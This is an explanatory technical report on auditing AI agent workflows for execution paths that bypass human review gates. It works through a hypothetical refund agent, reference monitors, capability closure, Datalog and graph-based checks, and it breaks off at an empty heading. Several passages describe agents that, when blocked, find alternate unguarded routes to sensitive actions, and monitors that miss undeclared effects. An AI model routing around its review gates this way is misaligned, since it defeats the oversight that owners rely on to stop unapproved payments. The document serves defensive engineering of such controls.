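# Checking an AI agent for execution paths that skip its review gates

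## What a review gate is and what it means to miss one

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and makes tool calls, together with the software that runs them. A tool call is a structured request to run a named operation with given arguments, such as a payment of a certain amount to a certain customer. Organisations often require approval before an agent performs operations that move money, delete data or publish text. A sensitive action is an operation that requires such approval. A review gate is the point where execution must stop until a person, a rule or another model allows the action.

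An agent can miss a review gate by following an unguarded path, which is a possible sequence of steps that reaches a sensitive action without a valid approval at that action's gate. Such a path may exist because a programmer put the gate on one route to a payment and overlooked another, or because a restart after a crash resumes the work just past the gate. Designers of shared computers faced the same problem in the early 1970s, when they had to keep one user's programs away from another user's files, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

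### How an agent runs

The model only produces output. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, reads that output, runs the tools, keeps the state and applies the controls. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools, and sends it to the model. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call, which is its final answer. A single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

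A gate sits between the request and the running of the tool. The harness parses the model's output, recognises a call to a payment tool and holds it until an answer arrives. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for a kit for building agents, describes several controls at this point. Developers can attach their own code to intercept, change or block a call. They can also list tools that the kit approves without asking and tools that it always blocks. In the default mode, the kit sends any call that the approval rules do not cover to the developer's permission function, or denies the call if there is none.

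When a gate denies a call, the run continues. The model receives the refusal as the result of the call, and according to Anthropic it then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. A working gate can therefore push an agent towards a route that has no gate. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports an experiment in which controls blocked 94% of the unsafe actions of agents that handle customer transactions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. These results come from one study, and the survey calls for independent replication, but the same thing can happen wherever an agent has two tools whose effects overlap.

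A review gate must, by definition, be able to stop an action, but many systems record approvals that could not have stopped anything. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, a 2026 design for governing agents, sorts approvals by how enforceable they were. In that design, a pre-execution gate can pause the agent before any side effect occurs. An "observe only" control receives its evidence after the action has run or the agent has aborted, so nobody can claim that it would have prevented the action. Only the pre-execution kind counts as a review gate in this report.

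### The refund agent

In a hypothetical shop, an agent answers complaints and compensates customers. The shop requires human approval for any payment above $100. Its developers have drawn the workflow as a graph with 10 nodes and 11 edges. Each node is a step, and each edge is a permitted move from one step to the next.

| Node | What happens | Next node |
|---|---|---|
| start | A complaint arrives | classify |
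| classify | The model labels the complaint | router |
| router | The model picks a remedy | draft_refund or draft_credit |
| draft_refund | The agent prepares a refund | human_review |
| human_review | A person approves or rejects the draft | issue_refund, or notify on rejection |
| issue_refund | The refund tool pays the customer | notify |
| draft_credit | The agent prepares store credit | issue_credit |
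| issue_credit | The credit tool adds the credit to the customer's account | notify |
| notify | The agent informs the customer | end |
| end | The run finishes | none |

Three complete routes lead from start to end. An approved refund passes through human_review and issue_refund. A rejected refund goes from human_review straight to notify, and no money moves. Store credit goes from router to draft_credit, issue_credit, notify and end without a person seeing it, although $400 of store credit has the same financial effect as a $400 refund. The developers presumably thought of "payment" as "refund" and so put the gate only on the refund route. A run can skip the gate just because a customer asks for credit or the model happens to select it.

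### Traces and safety properties

A trace is the recorded or hypothetical sequence of events in one run. The shop's rule is that no trace contains a payment above $100 that takes effect without a valid approval of that payment. This is a safety property, the term Lamport (1977) used in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* for a statement that something will not happen. A liveness property states that something must happen, for instance that every complaint eventually gets an answer.

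The difference has a practical side, which in 2000 Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out for programs that watch other programs run. Schneider represents executions as finite or infinite sequences of steps and adopts a later definition of Lamport's. Let G be the set of acceptable executions, σ any execution, σ[..i] its first i steps and τ any continuation. G is a safety property if and only if, for every σ,

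σ ∉ G ⇒ there is an i such that, for every τ, σ[..i]τ ∉ G

In words, every bad execution turns bad after a finite number of steps, and nothing that follows can repair it. In the trace where the refund agent grants $400 of store credit, the violation occurs at the fifth step, issue_credit, and neither a later apology to the manager nor an approval an hour afterwards undoes it. An auditor can therefore prove a violation with a finite recording, and a monitor that inspects each step before it happens may be able to prevent one. Schneider puts access control in this class because the forbidden sequences are exactly those that end with an attempt at an unacceptable operation. The approval requirement has the same form.

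Some requirements are not safety properties. For example, whether a secret flows from one variable to another in a given run depends partly on the values the variables take in other possible runs, so it can't be determined from a single trace. An agent can also satisfy a safety property without being useful, as a refund agent does if it never pays anyone. Any count of blocked actions should therefore be reported with the share of tasks completed.

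### The reference monitor and complete mediation

The US Air Force wanted to let people with different security clearances share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) dealt with the danger that a malicious user would write programs to attack the operating system from inside. Operating systems at the time had more than 100,000 instructions, and nearly all of them ran with unrestricted privilege, so a flaw anywhere could expose everything. Anderson judged that there was "no practical way" to validate all the control paths of such a system in execution.

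The proposed remedy was to shrink the part of the system that must be correct. A reference monitor is a protected component that checks every action before it takes effect. Anderson's version checks each reference a running program makes to data, another program or a device against the references the program's user is authorised to make. Anderson set three conditions on the mechanism that implements the monitor. It must be tamper-proof. It must always run, for the operating system's own code as well as for users' programs. And it must be small enough to analyse and test, which Anderson equated with being able to prove it correct.

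*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) states the second of these conditions as a design principle and names it complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The principle covers normal operation and also initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when designers are most tempted to let a trusted script bypass the check. The paper's glossary also defines a precursor of the review gate, the "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which is meant to give a person a chance to judge whether the access is needed.

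Two more of their observations explain how a shop can run the refund agent for months without noticing the gap. First, normal use rarely includes attempts to exercise unwanted access paths, so it doesn't reveal them. Second, a mistake in a mechanism that lists what to forbid usually lets something through unnoticed, whereas a mistake in one that grants permission explicitly usually blocks something legitimate, and somebody soon complains. The refund workflow is the first kind of mechanism, since it requires review for one named action and leaves every other action free.

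Agent developers have adopted the reference monitor almost unchanged. In *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing authorization rules, the agent proposes tool calls and a monitor checks each one before execution. The agent is not allowed to change the policy or issue approvals. *AgentBouncer* (2026) applies the idea one level lower, to the requests that running tools make to the operating system. It evaluates each request before the operating system carries it out, so a denied operation never takes effect.

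Such designs depend on assumptions that somebody has to verify for each agent. *Agenra* assumes that tools have only the effects they declare, that all relevant sends and writes pass through a point in its model, and that nobody can modify the monitor or the route by which calls reach the tools. Every tool is therefore part of the trusted base, the set of components that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. *Kairos* (2026), which places its monitor at the boundary of the host machine, notes that a monitor placed where the harness dispatches tool calls observes only the actions that the agent declares, which is a reason to doubt the assumption about effects.

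### Three ways a review can fail

When a payment goes out that a reviewer should have stopped, the cause may be a missing gate, a wrong decision or a mismatched approval. Each needs a different remedy, and path analysis helps little with wrong decisions.

When a gate is missing, the run reaches the sensitive action without a review, as in the store credit route. This often happens because a definition is too narrow. Schneider gives the example of a rule against sending messages after reading a file, which works only if the people who wrote it identified every way to send a message, including some "buried deep within the bowels" of the system. Codex's sandbox, a related control that limits the files and network addresses a command can reach, also has uneven coverage. Bolin explains that it applies only to the shell tool that comes with Codex, and tools from outside servers have to enforce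 their own guardrails. A gate can also be missing at run time even though it appears in the diagram. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a "misplaced barrier", where the running system can take a path that the validated plan does not contain, so the plan appears fully covered even though the execution is not.

A wrong decision occurs when a gate is in the right place and stops the run as intended, but the reviewer allows something that should have been refused. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which rules first deny dangerous actions, further rules automatically approve low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. If too many requests reach that person, "approval fatigue" sets in and they click approve by reflex. Automatic rules can also fail through what Bindschaedler and colleagues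 call over-broad automation, the use of a rule on cases that its checks never covered. In either case the path is guarded, and the fault lies with the reviewer or the rule. The run still has its approval, so its trace looks exactly like the trace of a sound run.

A mismatched approval is harder to see. Someone approved something, but a different action takes effect, or the circumstances have changed. Suppose a person approves a refund of $120, the customer writes again, the agent revises the draft to $210, and issue_refund pays $210. The trace contains human_review followed by issue_refund, in the order the diagram prescribes, but the $210 payment has no valid approval, so the path is unguarded. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) treats this weakness as structural because approval, changes in the case and the dispatch of the action happen at different times. A check that doesn't record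 the facts behind the approval cannot compare them with the facts at dispatch. In a case from *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), a company approves payment of an invoice and then blocks the vendor. The invoice and amount are unchanged, but the old approval should no longer authorize the payment.

*Beyond Approved Actions* proposes tying each approval to one execution. A change in the target, the value or the relevant state cancels the approval, and a retry or a second process cannot reuse it. Otherwise, a refund tool that times out and tries again could pay twice on one approval. Bindschaedler and colleagues ask for similar evidence at the moment of action that the executed item matches the reviewed one, that the policy version is the one in force when the transaction began, and that the approval belongs to the path the run actually took. In the shop, a signature on a refund would therefore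 not cover store credit for the same customer. A log entry that reads "Alice approved" is also insufficient because it does not identify what Alice saw. Saltzer and Schroeder had already advised scepticism towards any system that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier authority check.

### What a complete list would contain

Anyone who claims to have found all the unguarded paths is claiming that the analysis was sound. Møller's *Static Program Analysis* frames soundness as whether an analysis safely approximates the program's actual behaviour. For review gates, a sound analysis misses no violation within its stated model, though it may raise false alarms. Analyses usually achieve soundness through over-approximation, which means using a model that includes every real behaviour and possibly some impossible ones.

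Because the refund graph holds no amounts, an analysis that reads only the graph must assume that any payment could exceed $100, so it reports the store credit route. If the code of draft_credit in fact refused to prepare more than $50, the report would be a false alarm, and a developer would lose some time over it. Missing a real path is worse. If a retry routine in the harness can call issue_refund directly but the graph has no edge for that call, an analysis can be sound for the graph and still miss the path on which the shop loses money.

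Each entry in a complete list would therefore have to name the sensitive action and where the run began, such as a new complaint or a recovery after a crash. It would give the steps in between and the conditions under which a run takes them, such as an amount above $100 and the router choosing store credit. It would also say whether the approval is missing or covers a different amount, a different path or an earlier state of the case. The list would have to cover every operation that has the effect the rule governs, whatever the developers named it.

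For the refund graph as drawn, such a list is short, because the graph has no cycles and only three complete routes. If an extra edge leads from a rejection at human_review back to router, so that the model can propose something else, much as when a harness returns a denial to the model, a run can go through any number of rejections before it ends. After each number of rejections, it can still finish in the three original ways, so a limit of N returns to the router allows 3(N + 1) complete paths, and without a limit there are infinitely many. Each path is finite, and the graph has only 10 nodes and 12 edges. In Anthropic's kit, the number of rounds has no limit unless the developer sets one.

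Other cycles make the number of possible paths grow much faster. Suppose instead that a customer's reply leads from notify back to classify. Each pass through the original graph offers three routes, so ten passes allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 paths. Only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them avoid store credit, and the other 58,025 contain at least one payment that no person reviewed. Lamport made a similar point about programs that run several processes at once, which have too many possible execution sequences to test exhaustively.

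An infinite list may still have a finite description. A violation of a safety property shows after finitely many steps, so each entry can stop at the first payment that lacks a valid approval. Entries that differ only in how many times they repeat a cycle can then share a line. In the graph with the edge from human_review back to router, one such line would be "any number of rejected refunds, then draft_credit, then issue_credit."

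## Listing the actions that need review

Every later check depends on the list of sensitive actions. If an action is missing from it, nobody will search for paths to that action, and the analysis won't report any that skip review. Suppose an auditor of the refund workflow checks the rule "no path reaches issue_refund without passing through human_review". The only edge into issue_refund comes from human_review, so the rule holds, but the agent can still issue store credit without review. The rule covers only one tool, while the shop cares about every way of giving a customer money.

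A better inventory starts from effects, which are changes that a tool call makes outside the agent, such as a higher balance in a customer's account. The shop lists the effects it wants reviewed, then writes beside each one the tools that can produce it. Beside "The customer gains something of value", it would write issue_refund and issue_credit, along with any tool that cancels an invoice or ships a free replacement.

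### What the limit counts

The shop requires approval only for refunds above $100, so suppose its developers add an edge that lets smaller refunds skip human_review. The agent could then pay two $60 refunds for the same complaint, a total of $120 without approval, even though each call is under the limit. This can happen if the customer writes twice, or if the model splits a $120 refund after the gate blocks it.

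Let a₁, …, aₙ be the payments that the agent has made without approval. A per-call limit requires aᵢ ≤ 100 for each i. A cumulative limit requires a₁ + … + aₙ ≤ 100. Both are safety properties, but they reject different traces:

| Trace | Limit on each issue_refund call | Limit on each payment by any tool | Limit on the total from all tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 store credit, no approval | accepts | rejects | rejects |
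| Two $60 refunds, no approval | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| $60 refund and $60 store credit, no approval | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| $120 refund with valid approval | accepts | accepts | accepts |

Whoever writes the cumulative rule has to decide whether the total runs per complaint, per customer or per month. The total must also count across tools, since separate limits for refunds and credit would let $200 through. Because a second complaint usually starts a new run, the harness has to keep the total in a record that persists between runs. Otherwise the total resets to zero each time, and the rule is weaker than the shop intended.

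### From a loss to an enforceable rule

The shop could identify "the customer gains something of value" by inspecting its own workflow, but a systematic method helps with less obvious effects. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety-engineering method for finding hazards in the interactions between components, even when each component works as designed. It is widely used in aviation and for autonomous vehicles. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapted it to agents in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*.

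Their example is a calendar agent with tools to list events, update events and send email. A user books an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in an email to a colleague. This happens without an attacker or a tool malfunction.

The analysis begins with the people the agent affects, here the user and the other attendees. For each, the analyst lists what they value and turns each value into a possible loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. Attendees value timely notice, so another is a late update. The analyst then identifies which system behaviours could cause each loss, decides which losses are serious enough to address, and derives requirements from those. For the calendar, one requirement is that notification emails contain only essential details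 unless the user authorises more, and another is that the agent promptly tells attendees about every change.

No program can check a word like "essential", so the last step rewrites each requirement as a specification about tool calls and data. The first requirement becomes a rule that non-attendees may not see event details, that anything derived from private data is at least as private, and that no send_email call may include data its recipient may not see. The second becomes a rule that each update_event call must be directly followed by one email to every attendee. This rule is about the order of calls, so a temporal formula can express it.

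For the refund agent, the same steps might run as follows. The owner values control over spending, and the loss is money given away without approval. The behaviours that could cause it include a large refund, a large credit, and a series of small refunds or credits. The requirement is that a person approves generous compensation. The specification is that before any call that gives a customer anything of value, the harness adds the amount to that customer's unapproved total for the complaint, and holds the call for approval if the new total exceeds $100.

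Doshi and colleagues sort specifications into four tiers of enforcement. A blocklist denies a flow, a mustlist requires one, an allowlist permits one without asking, and a confirmation tier sends the decision to the user. Rules in different tiers can conflict. For example, one conservative policy they consider blocks send_email after list_events to keep private details out of emails. Combined with the mandatory notification, this policy would leave an agent with no permitted next step after it reads the calendar and then moves a meeting. They also mention hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email, which avoids the conflict. An analyst therefore has to check the rules together as well as one by one.

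The rules also depend on facts about each tool. Agents often reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting the two. MCP makes descriptions of a tool's behaviour optional and advises treating tools as untrusted. Doshi and colleagues propose mandatory labels for what a tool can do, how confidential its data is and how far to trust its output. A label may be "unsure", which can trigger a confirmation. That is a sensible default for a review inventory, since a false alarm does less harm than failing to flag a payment.

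To test the idea, they modelled the labelled protocol in Alloy, a modelling language whose analyser searches every trace up to a fixed size. The analyser quickly found leaks when the policies were absent but none when they were applied, and the policies still allowed harmless traces such as rescheduling an event and notifying the participants. This result applies to a model, assumes its labels are correct, and covers only traces up to the fixed size. They left a policy engine that intercepts real tool calls for future work.

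### Reading a tool's code

The tool's developer usually supplies its label, so the label is only as reliable as the developer. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) derive the description from the code instead. Their example is a write_file tool whose documentation says it writes text to a file. The code also sends the tool's name and the length of the text to a metrics service. Nothing in the documentation would lead a client to withhold the tool from a confidential project.

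Their method is static analysis, which examines a program without running it and considers all its possible executions. The analyser starts at a tool's entry point and traces the flow of data until it reaches library functions that act on the outside world, such as by writing files or opening network connections. People have to annotate these functions with their effects beforehand. If a tool bypasses the annotated functions by calling the operating system directly, the analyser should either reject the tool or assume the call has a very broad effect.

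The output is a synopsis, a short list of which inputs can influence which effects. The synopsis for write_file has three lines: the path affects a file write, the content affects a file write, and the content affects a network write. The third line exposes the metrics. Before each call, a client-side policy engine compares the synopsis with the policy in force.

The synopsis lists kinds of effect but not their targets. It shows that write_file can write a file, but the path is known only at run time. A policy that permits writes in only one folder would therefore have to reject the tool altogether. To avoid this, Adam and colleagues ask developers to wrap each such operation in a small sandbox that checks the actual path against the policy for that call. A second analysis pass verifies that every effect is wrapped and that the code never changes the policy it receives.

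They tested this on a real tool server in three scenarios, each with one variant that the user intended and one that broke the policy. With no protection, all six variants ran. A fixed sandbox around the whole server handled three correctly. The synopsis alone handled five correctly and wrongly blocked one intended file write, and the synopsis with per-call sandboxes handled all six correctly. Six cases chosen by the designers show that the method can work, but give little evidence of how often it would fail on other servers. An oracle supplied the policies, so the experiment did not test whether anyone can write them correctly.

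This kind of analysis helps the shop most by shortening the list. One tool on the tested server only generates a plan and has no outside effects, so the policy engine can allow it under any policy. If the shop's classify step uses a tool like that, the auditor can remove it from the list. The analysis can also reveal unexpected effects. If it found a network write in draft_credit, which is described as preparing store credit, somebody should find out why a preparation step contacts another machine.

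It can't identify a payment, though. The refund tool and the email tool probably both send web requests, and the prototype distinguishes them only by domain. Adam and colleagues note that reading a social media post and publishing one can involve the same domain. The prototype also can't handle databases or shell commands. A person still has to read the payment provider's documentation and record which requests move money.

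The prototype also handles only tools written in Rust, while many tool servers use Python or JavaScript, which are much harder to analyse soundly. When a tool runs on somebody else's server, the client also needs evidence that the running program is the one the analyser examined. The full design relies on security hardware to attest to this.

### Tools that are harmless apart

An inventory that covers each tool separately can miss effects that require two tools, even if every entry is correct. Suppose the shop gives its agent a tool called create_voucher, which generates valid voucher codes for staff to hand out in the store. The tool by itself gives customers nothing, because the code stays inside the company. The agent can already send messages to customers, which is also harmless by itself. With both tools, the agent can send a customer a working code.

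*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a way to compute such combinations. It uses a directed hypergraph whose nodes are capabilities, meaning things the agent can do or has obtained. A hyperarc (S, T) is a rule that an agent with every capability in the set S also gets those in T. An ordinary graph edge has a single source, so it cannot express that two capabilities are both needed without an extra node for the combination.

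The closure of a starting set A, written cl(A), is everything that the agent can eventually reach from A. Formally, it is the smallest set C that contains A and satisfies

S ⊆ C ⇒ T ⊆ C, for every hyperarc (S, T)

The analyst computes the closure cl(A) by starting with C₀ = A, adding the results of every rule whose conditions the current set meets, and repeating until nothing changes. The analyst also names a forbidden set F of effects that must not occur. A is safe if cl(A) ∩ F = ∅.

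In the voucher example there are four nodes: create_voucher, send_message, voucher_code and customer_credit. The last means that the customer holds a valid code, and it is the only member of F. There are two hyperarcs:

- {create_voucher} → {voucher_code}
- {voucher_code, send_message} → {customer_credit}

| Starting set | First round adds | Second round adds | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {create_voucher} | voucher_code | nothing | yes |
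| {send_message} | nothing | nothing | yes |
| {create_voucher, send_message} | voucher_code | customer_credit | no |

Spera calls this non-compositionality: two sets can each be safe while their union is not. The smallest case has three nodes and one hyperarc, {u₁, u₂} → {f}. This cannot happen in a graph where every edge has one source, because anything reachable from the union is already reachable from one of its members. Spera acknowledges that the phenomenon is old, and security researchers have studied for decades how people combine privileges to gain more. An agent's owner has to recompute the closure of the whole set whenever a tool is added, because approving tools one at a time can miss unsafe combinations, and testing pairs can miss a rule with three conditions. Removing a tool is always harmless in this model, since a smaller starting set can never reach more.

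Rules with several conditions seem to be common. Spera found at least one in 42.6% of 900 multi-tool runs from two public benchmarks. This figure measures how often an ordinary graph would misdescribe the dependencies. It doesn't measure how often tools are dangerous together, since most of these combinations presumably lead to nothing forbidden.

The model represents a review gate as an extra condition on a rule. If a gate stops messages that contain voucher codes, the second rule becomes {voucher_code, send_message, approval} → {customer_credit}. The auditor leaves that approval out of the starting set, and any forbidden effect that still appears in the closure is reachable without it. The auditor tests one gate at a time and keeps the other approvals in the starting set, because an approved action may make an unapproved one possible.

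However, capabilities in the model never expire. For a voucher code, this assumption can at worst cause a false alarm. But it is dangerous for approvals, because an approval in the model remains valid for every later payment. The closure therefore cannot detect the reuse of an old approval.

### The same check in Datalog

Nobody has to write new software to compute closures. Datalog is a long-established language for querying databases, in which a program consists of facts and if-then rules and the engine derives everything that follows. Spera (2026), in *Capability Safety as Datalog*, proves that capability hypergraphs are equivalent to its propositional fragment, where rules contain no variables. The voucher example becomes:

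- has(create_voucher) ⇒ has(voucher_code)
- has(voucher_code) ∧ has(send_message) ⇒ has(customer_credit)
- has(customer_credit) ⇒ forbidden

The engine takes the starting tools as facts, and that set of tools is safe exactly when the engine cannot derive "forbidden". If it can, the derivation lists the rules in the order the engine used them, which shows the auditor the steps that need review.

Computing one closure takes O(n + mk) time for n capabilities, m rules and at most k conditions per rule. The algorithm counts each rule's unmet conditions, lowers the count whenever one becomes true, and applies the rule when the count reaches zero. For 200 capabilities and 1,000 rules with up to four conditions each, n + mk is 4,200, so the computation takes a fraction of a second.

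Some related questions take more computation. Spera defines an audit surface that also covers what the agent could safely acquire next, and recomputing it takes O(n(n + mk)) time. After a change of size |Δ|, standard Datalog techniques can update it in O(|Δ|(n + mk)) time, so small edits to a large tool set require much less computation than starting over.

An owner might also want a list of every minimal unsafe set, which is a combination that reaches a forbidden effect but would no longer reach it if any one member were removed. The owner can test a given set B by computing |B| + 1 closures, one for B and one for each set with a single member missing. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets is harder because there can be exponentially many. If a forbidden effect needs 20 ingredients and two different tools can supply each one, the 40 tools form 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 minimal unsafe sets.

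The propositional fragment also cannot express a cumulative refund limit of $100, because the first $60 refund makes the fact has(refund) true and a second refund changes nothing. The closure finds the tools and combinations that belong in the inventory, but the gate itself has to keep the total. The closure also cannot find a combination whose rule nobody wrote down. If the analyst forgets that messages can carry voucher codes, the engine will report the pair as safe.

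### Errors in writing the rule down

Few companies employ anyone who writes formal rules, so they may want a language model to translate their policies into rules. Dantas and colleagues regard this translation as the field's bottleneck. They report that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations on one benchmark preserved the meaning of the original text, though they rate the certainty of these percentages as "Very Low", the lowest grade on their scale. A checker that works from a wrong rule can find no violation in an unsafe plan and so give false assurance.

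The figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which tested GPT-4o, o1-mini and three sizes of Google's open model Gemma 2. The models were given descriptions of small planning puzzles about stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles, and translated them into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). PDDL states the objects, the starting situation and the goal so that a planning program can search for a solution. To check whether each translation meant the same as its reference, *Planetarium* turned both into graphs, added any facts that the goal implied, and tested whether the graphs matched.

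Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% were valid PDDL and 94.4% described a solvable problem, but only 24.8% described the right one. The 34.2% figure is for the largest Gemma 2 model after training on the task, so 24.8% and 34.2% are results for two models under different conditions, not a range for language models in general. Many of the errors occurred because the models added object types that the supplied puzzle definition didn't use. Accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored those types.

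The figures are out of date for strong models. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tested newer models on about 60 problems from the same benchmark. On the first attempt, without a worked example, GPT-5.5 was semantically correct in 93.2% of cases and Opus 4.7 in 96.7%. The small GPT-4.1-mini was correct in 18.3%, so the old warning still applies to teams that use a cheap model for this task.

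The evidence is less reassuring for rules about money, because they involve numbers. On 60 problems with numeric quantities or durations, the final outputs of the two strong models matched the reference in only 7% to 25% of cases, although the automatic checks accepted at least 93%. A correct translation can fail this strict match, so these figures are not error rates, but it remains unclear how many of the accepted translations were correct. Adding a second model as reviewer doesn't resolve this. When Rosa and colleagues inspected 24 outputs by hand, their model critic agreed with them on 13, and it had accepted three of the seven translations they judged unfaithful.

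The kind of error most relevant to review rules is producing a formal statement for something the available vocabulary cannot express, and it appears in a different test. For *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) collected 90 informally worded goals from employees of their company, half of which the vocabulary could not express. Six models from 2025 handled 92% to 96% of the goals correctly, but each produced a formal goal for two to four of the 45 inexpressible ones. An earlier prompt had led to many more such errors. The researchers reduced them by listing reasons why a goal might be impossible to express and telling the model to say so.

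The shop's cumulative limit could fail in this way. If the formal vocabulary has the amount of each call but no running total, a model may turn "more than $100 in total" into a limit on each call. The result is valid and looks reasonable, but it lets two $60 refunds through. None of these studies tested approval rules, so they don't provide an error rate for them. Even if each rule has a 95% chance of being translated correctly, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 rules in a policy are correct is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

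Someone who cannot read the formal rule, such as the shop's manager, can still test it by supplying traces whose correct verdicts are known. The four traces in the table of refunds and credits would expose both the rule that covers only issue_refund and the one that limits only single payments. Each disagreement between the rule and a known verdict means that either the translation is faulty or the shop had not fully decided its policy.

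## Checking a declared workflow graph

The easiest agents to check are those whose developers declare the steps in advance, as a graph that a framework runs. LangChain's LangGraph framework works this way. An auditor can read the permitted order of steps from the graph, and a computer can check every path through it, including paths that no customer has triggered yet. The refund workflow already has this form, and the inventory of effects marks two of its tools, issue_refund and issue_credit, as sensitive.

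### Searching with the gates removed

To find unguarded paths, delete every review gate from the graph, along with the edges into and out of it. Then search from the start node along the remaining edges, and report each sensitive tool that the search reaches. A path that avoids every gate survives the deletion, so the search finds it. If every path to a tool passes through a gate, the deletion breaks them all. Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, give this algorithm and prove that it is sound. With G for the graph, H for the set of gates, S for the set of sensitive tools and v₀ for the start, the check passes exactly when

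Reach(G − H, v₀) ∩ S = ∅

where Reach(G − H, v₀) is the set of nodes that the search finds after the deletion.

In the refund graph, deleting human_review also removes three of the 11 edges. A breadth-first search, which visits nodes in order of their distance from the start, then finds the following:

| Steps from start | Nodes reached |
|---|---|
| 0 | start |
| 1 | classify |
| 2 | router |
| 3 | draft_refund, draft_credit |
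| 4 | issue_credit |
| 5 | notify |
| 6 | end |

The search never reaches issue_refund, so that tool passes, but the check fails because the search reaches issue_credit. The search records how it first arrived at each node, so it can also print a witness path, which is a route that shows the violation. Here the witness path is start, classify, router, draft_credit, issue_credit. No unguarded path to issue_credit is shorter.

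Cycles don't slow the search down. If a customer's reply leads from notify back to classify, there are 59,049 possible paths through ten passes of the workflow, but the search still visits the same eight nodes. It runs in O(|V| + |E|) time, where |V| and |E| are the numbers of nodes and edges.

A witness is only one path, and repairing it may leave others open. To find every node on an unguarded path, the auditor can take the graph without gates and run a second search backwards from the tool. The nodes that both searches reach are exactly the ones on unguarded paths. For issue_credit in the original graph, these are the five nodes of the witness, so there is nothing else to repair.

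The auditor also has to decide which gates count for which tool. The check in *Agentproof* deletes all human nodes at once, so any human step on the way to a tool satisfies it. It would pass even if the only human step before issue_credit was a staff member choosing the language of the reply. It is safer to run a separate search for each sensitive tool and delete only the gates where someone can refuse that tool's action.

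### Dominators and cuts

Compiler writers use the same idea under another name. A node d dominates a node n if every path from the start to n passes through d. The start's only dominator is itself, and for every other reachable node

Dom(n) = {n} ∪ ⋂ Dom(p), over all nodes p with an edge into n

An algorithm can start by assuming that every node dominates every other, then apply this equation until nothing changes. In the refund graph, the dominators of issue_refund are start, classify, router, draft_refund, human_review and issue_refund itself. The dominators of issue_credit are start, classify, router, draft_credit and issue_credit. The second list does not include human_review, so the graph has a path that issues store credit without human review.

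Dominators are less suitable when different gates cover different routes to the same action. Suppose a finance reviewer handles refunds, a shop manager handles credit, and both routes end at one shared payment node. Neither reviewer dominates that node, because a run can reach it through the other. Together they form a cut, a set of nodes whose removal separates the start from the payment. The deletion search tests for a cut directly, so it would correctly pass this graph, while a test for a single dominating gate would wrongly flag it.

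Cuts also help decide where to put a missing gate. The smallest cut in the refund graph is the single node router, since every route passes through it. But a reviewer there would have no draft or amount to judge. The routes to the two payments share no node after router, so a cut there needs at least two nodes. The shop can add a second gate to the credit route, or redirect both routes through human_review.

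Redirecting both routes gives the graph edges from both drafts into human_review and from human_review to both payment tools. The deletion check passes, but a run can go from draft_refund through human_review to issue_credit, so a person approves a refund and the agent issues credit. Separate review nodes for refunds and credit rule out this path, but they don't ensure that the agent pays the amount the reviewer saw. Ensuring that requires an approval record that the system checks at payment time.

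### Rules about order

The deletion check also cannot detect two payments on one approval. Suppose the developers add an edge from issue_refund back to itself so the harness retries the payment after a timeout. Every path to issue_refund still passes through human_review, but a run can now pay twice after a single review. To catch this, the analysis has to track whether a payment has already used the approval.

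A finite automaton can hold that memory. It is a machine with a fixed set of states that reads events one at a time and changes state according to a table. For the shop, three states are enough:

| Current state | After "approve" | After "pay" |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | Approval held | Violation |
| Approval held | Approval held | No approval |
| Violation | Violation | Violation |

All other events leave the state unchanged. The automaton starts in "No approval", and each payment uses up the approval it relies on.

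A visit to human_review can end in either approval or rejection, so the auditor should add a node called approved between human_review and issue_refund before running the check. The approved node emits the event "approve", and the two payment tools emit "pay". The graph now has 11 nodes and 12 edges.

The analysis then searches pairs (v, q), where v is a node and q is the automaton's state after reading v's event. For each edge from v to u, the search moves from (v, q) to (u, δ(q, σ(u))), where σ(u) is the event that u emits and δ is the automaton's transition table. These pairs and moves form the product of the graph and the automaton. The product has at most |V| × |Q| pairs, here 11 nodes × 3 states = 33, however many paths the graph contains.

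In this case, the search reaches only 11 pairs if it stops at violations. It reaches `approved` with an approval held, and `issue_refund` uses up that approval. It reaches `issue_credit` with no approval held and reports a violation, with the same witness as before. If the developers add the retry edge, the search finds one more pair, a second visit to `issue_refund` in the state "Violation". A timed-out call may not have moved any money, so the developers still have to find out whether the payment provider ignores duplicate requests.

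Xavier and colleagues build the product slightly differently. In their soundness proof, the automaton reads a node's event when the search leaves the node. As the proof is worded, the automaton would never read the event of a payment node with no outgoing edge, although their separate check for dead ends would flag the node. Reading the event on arrival avoids this problem.

### Approval after the fact

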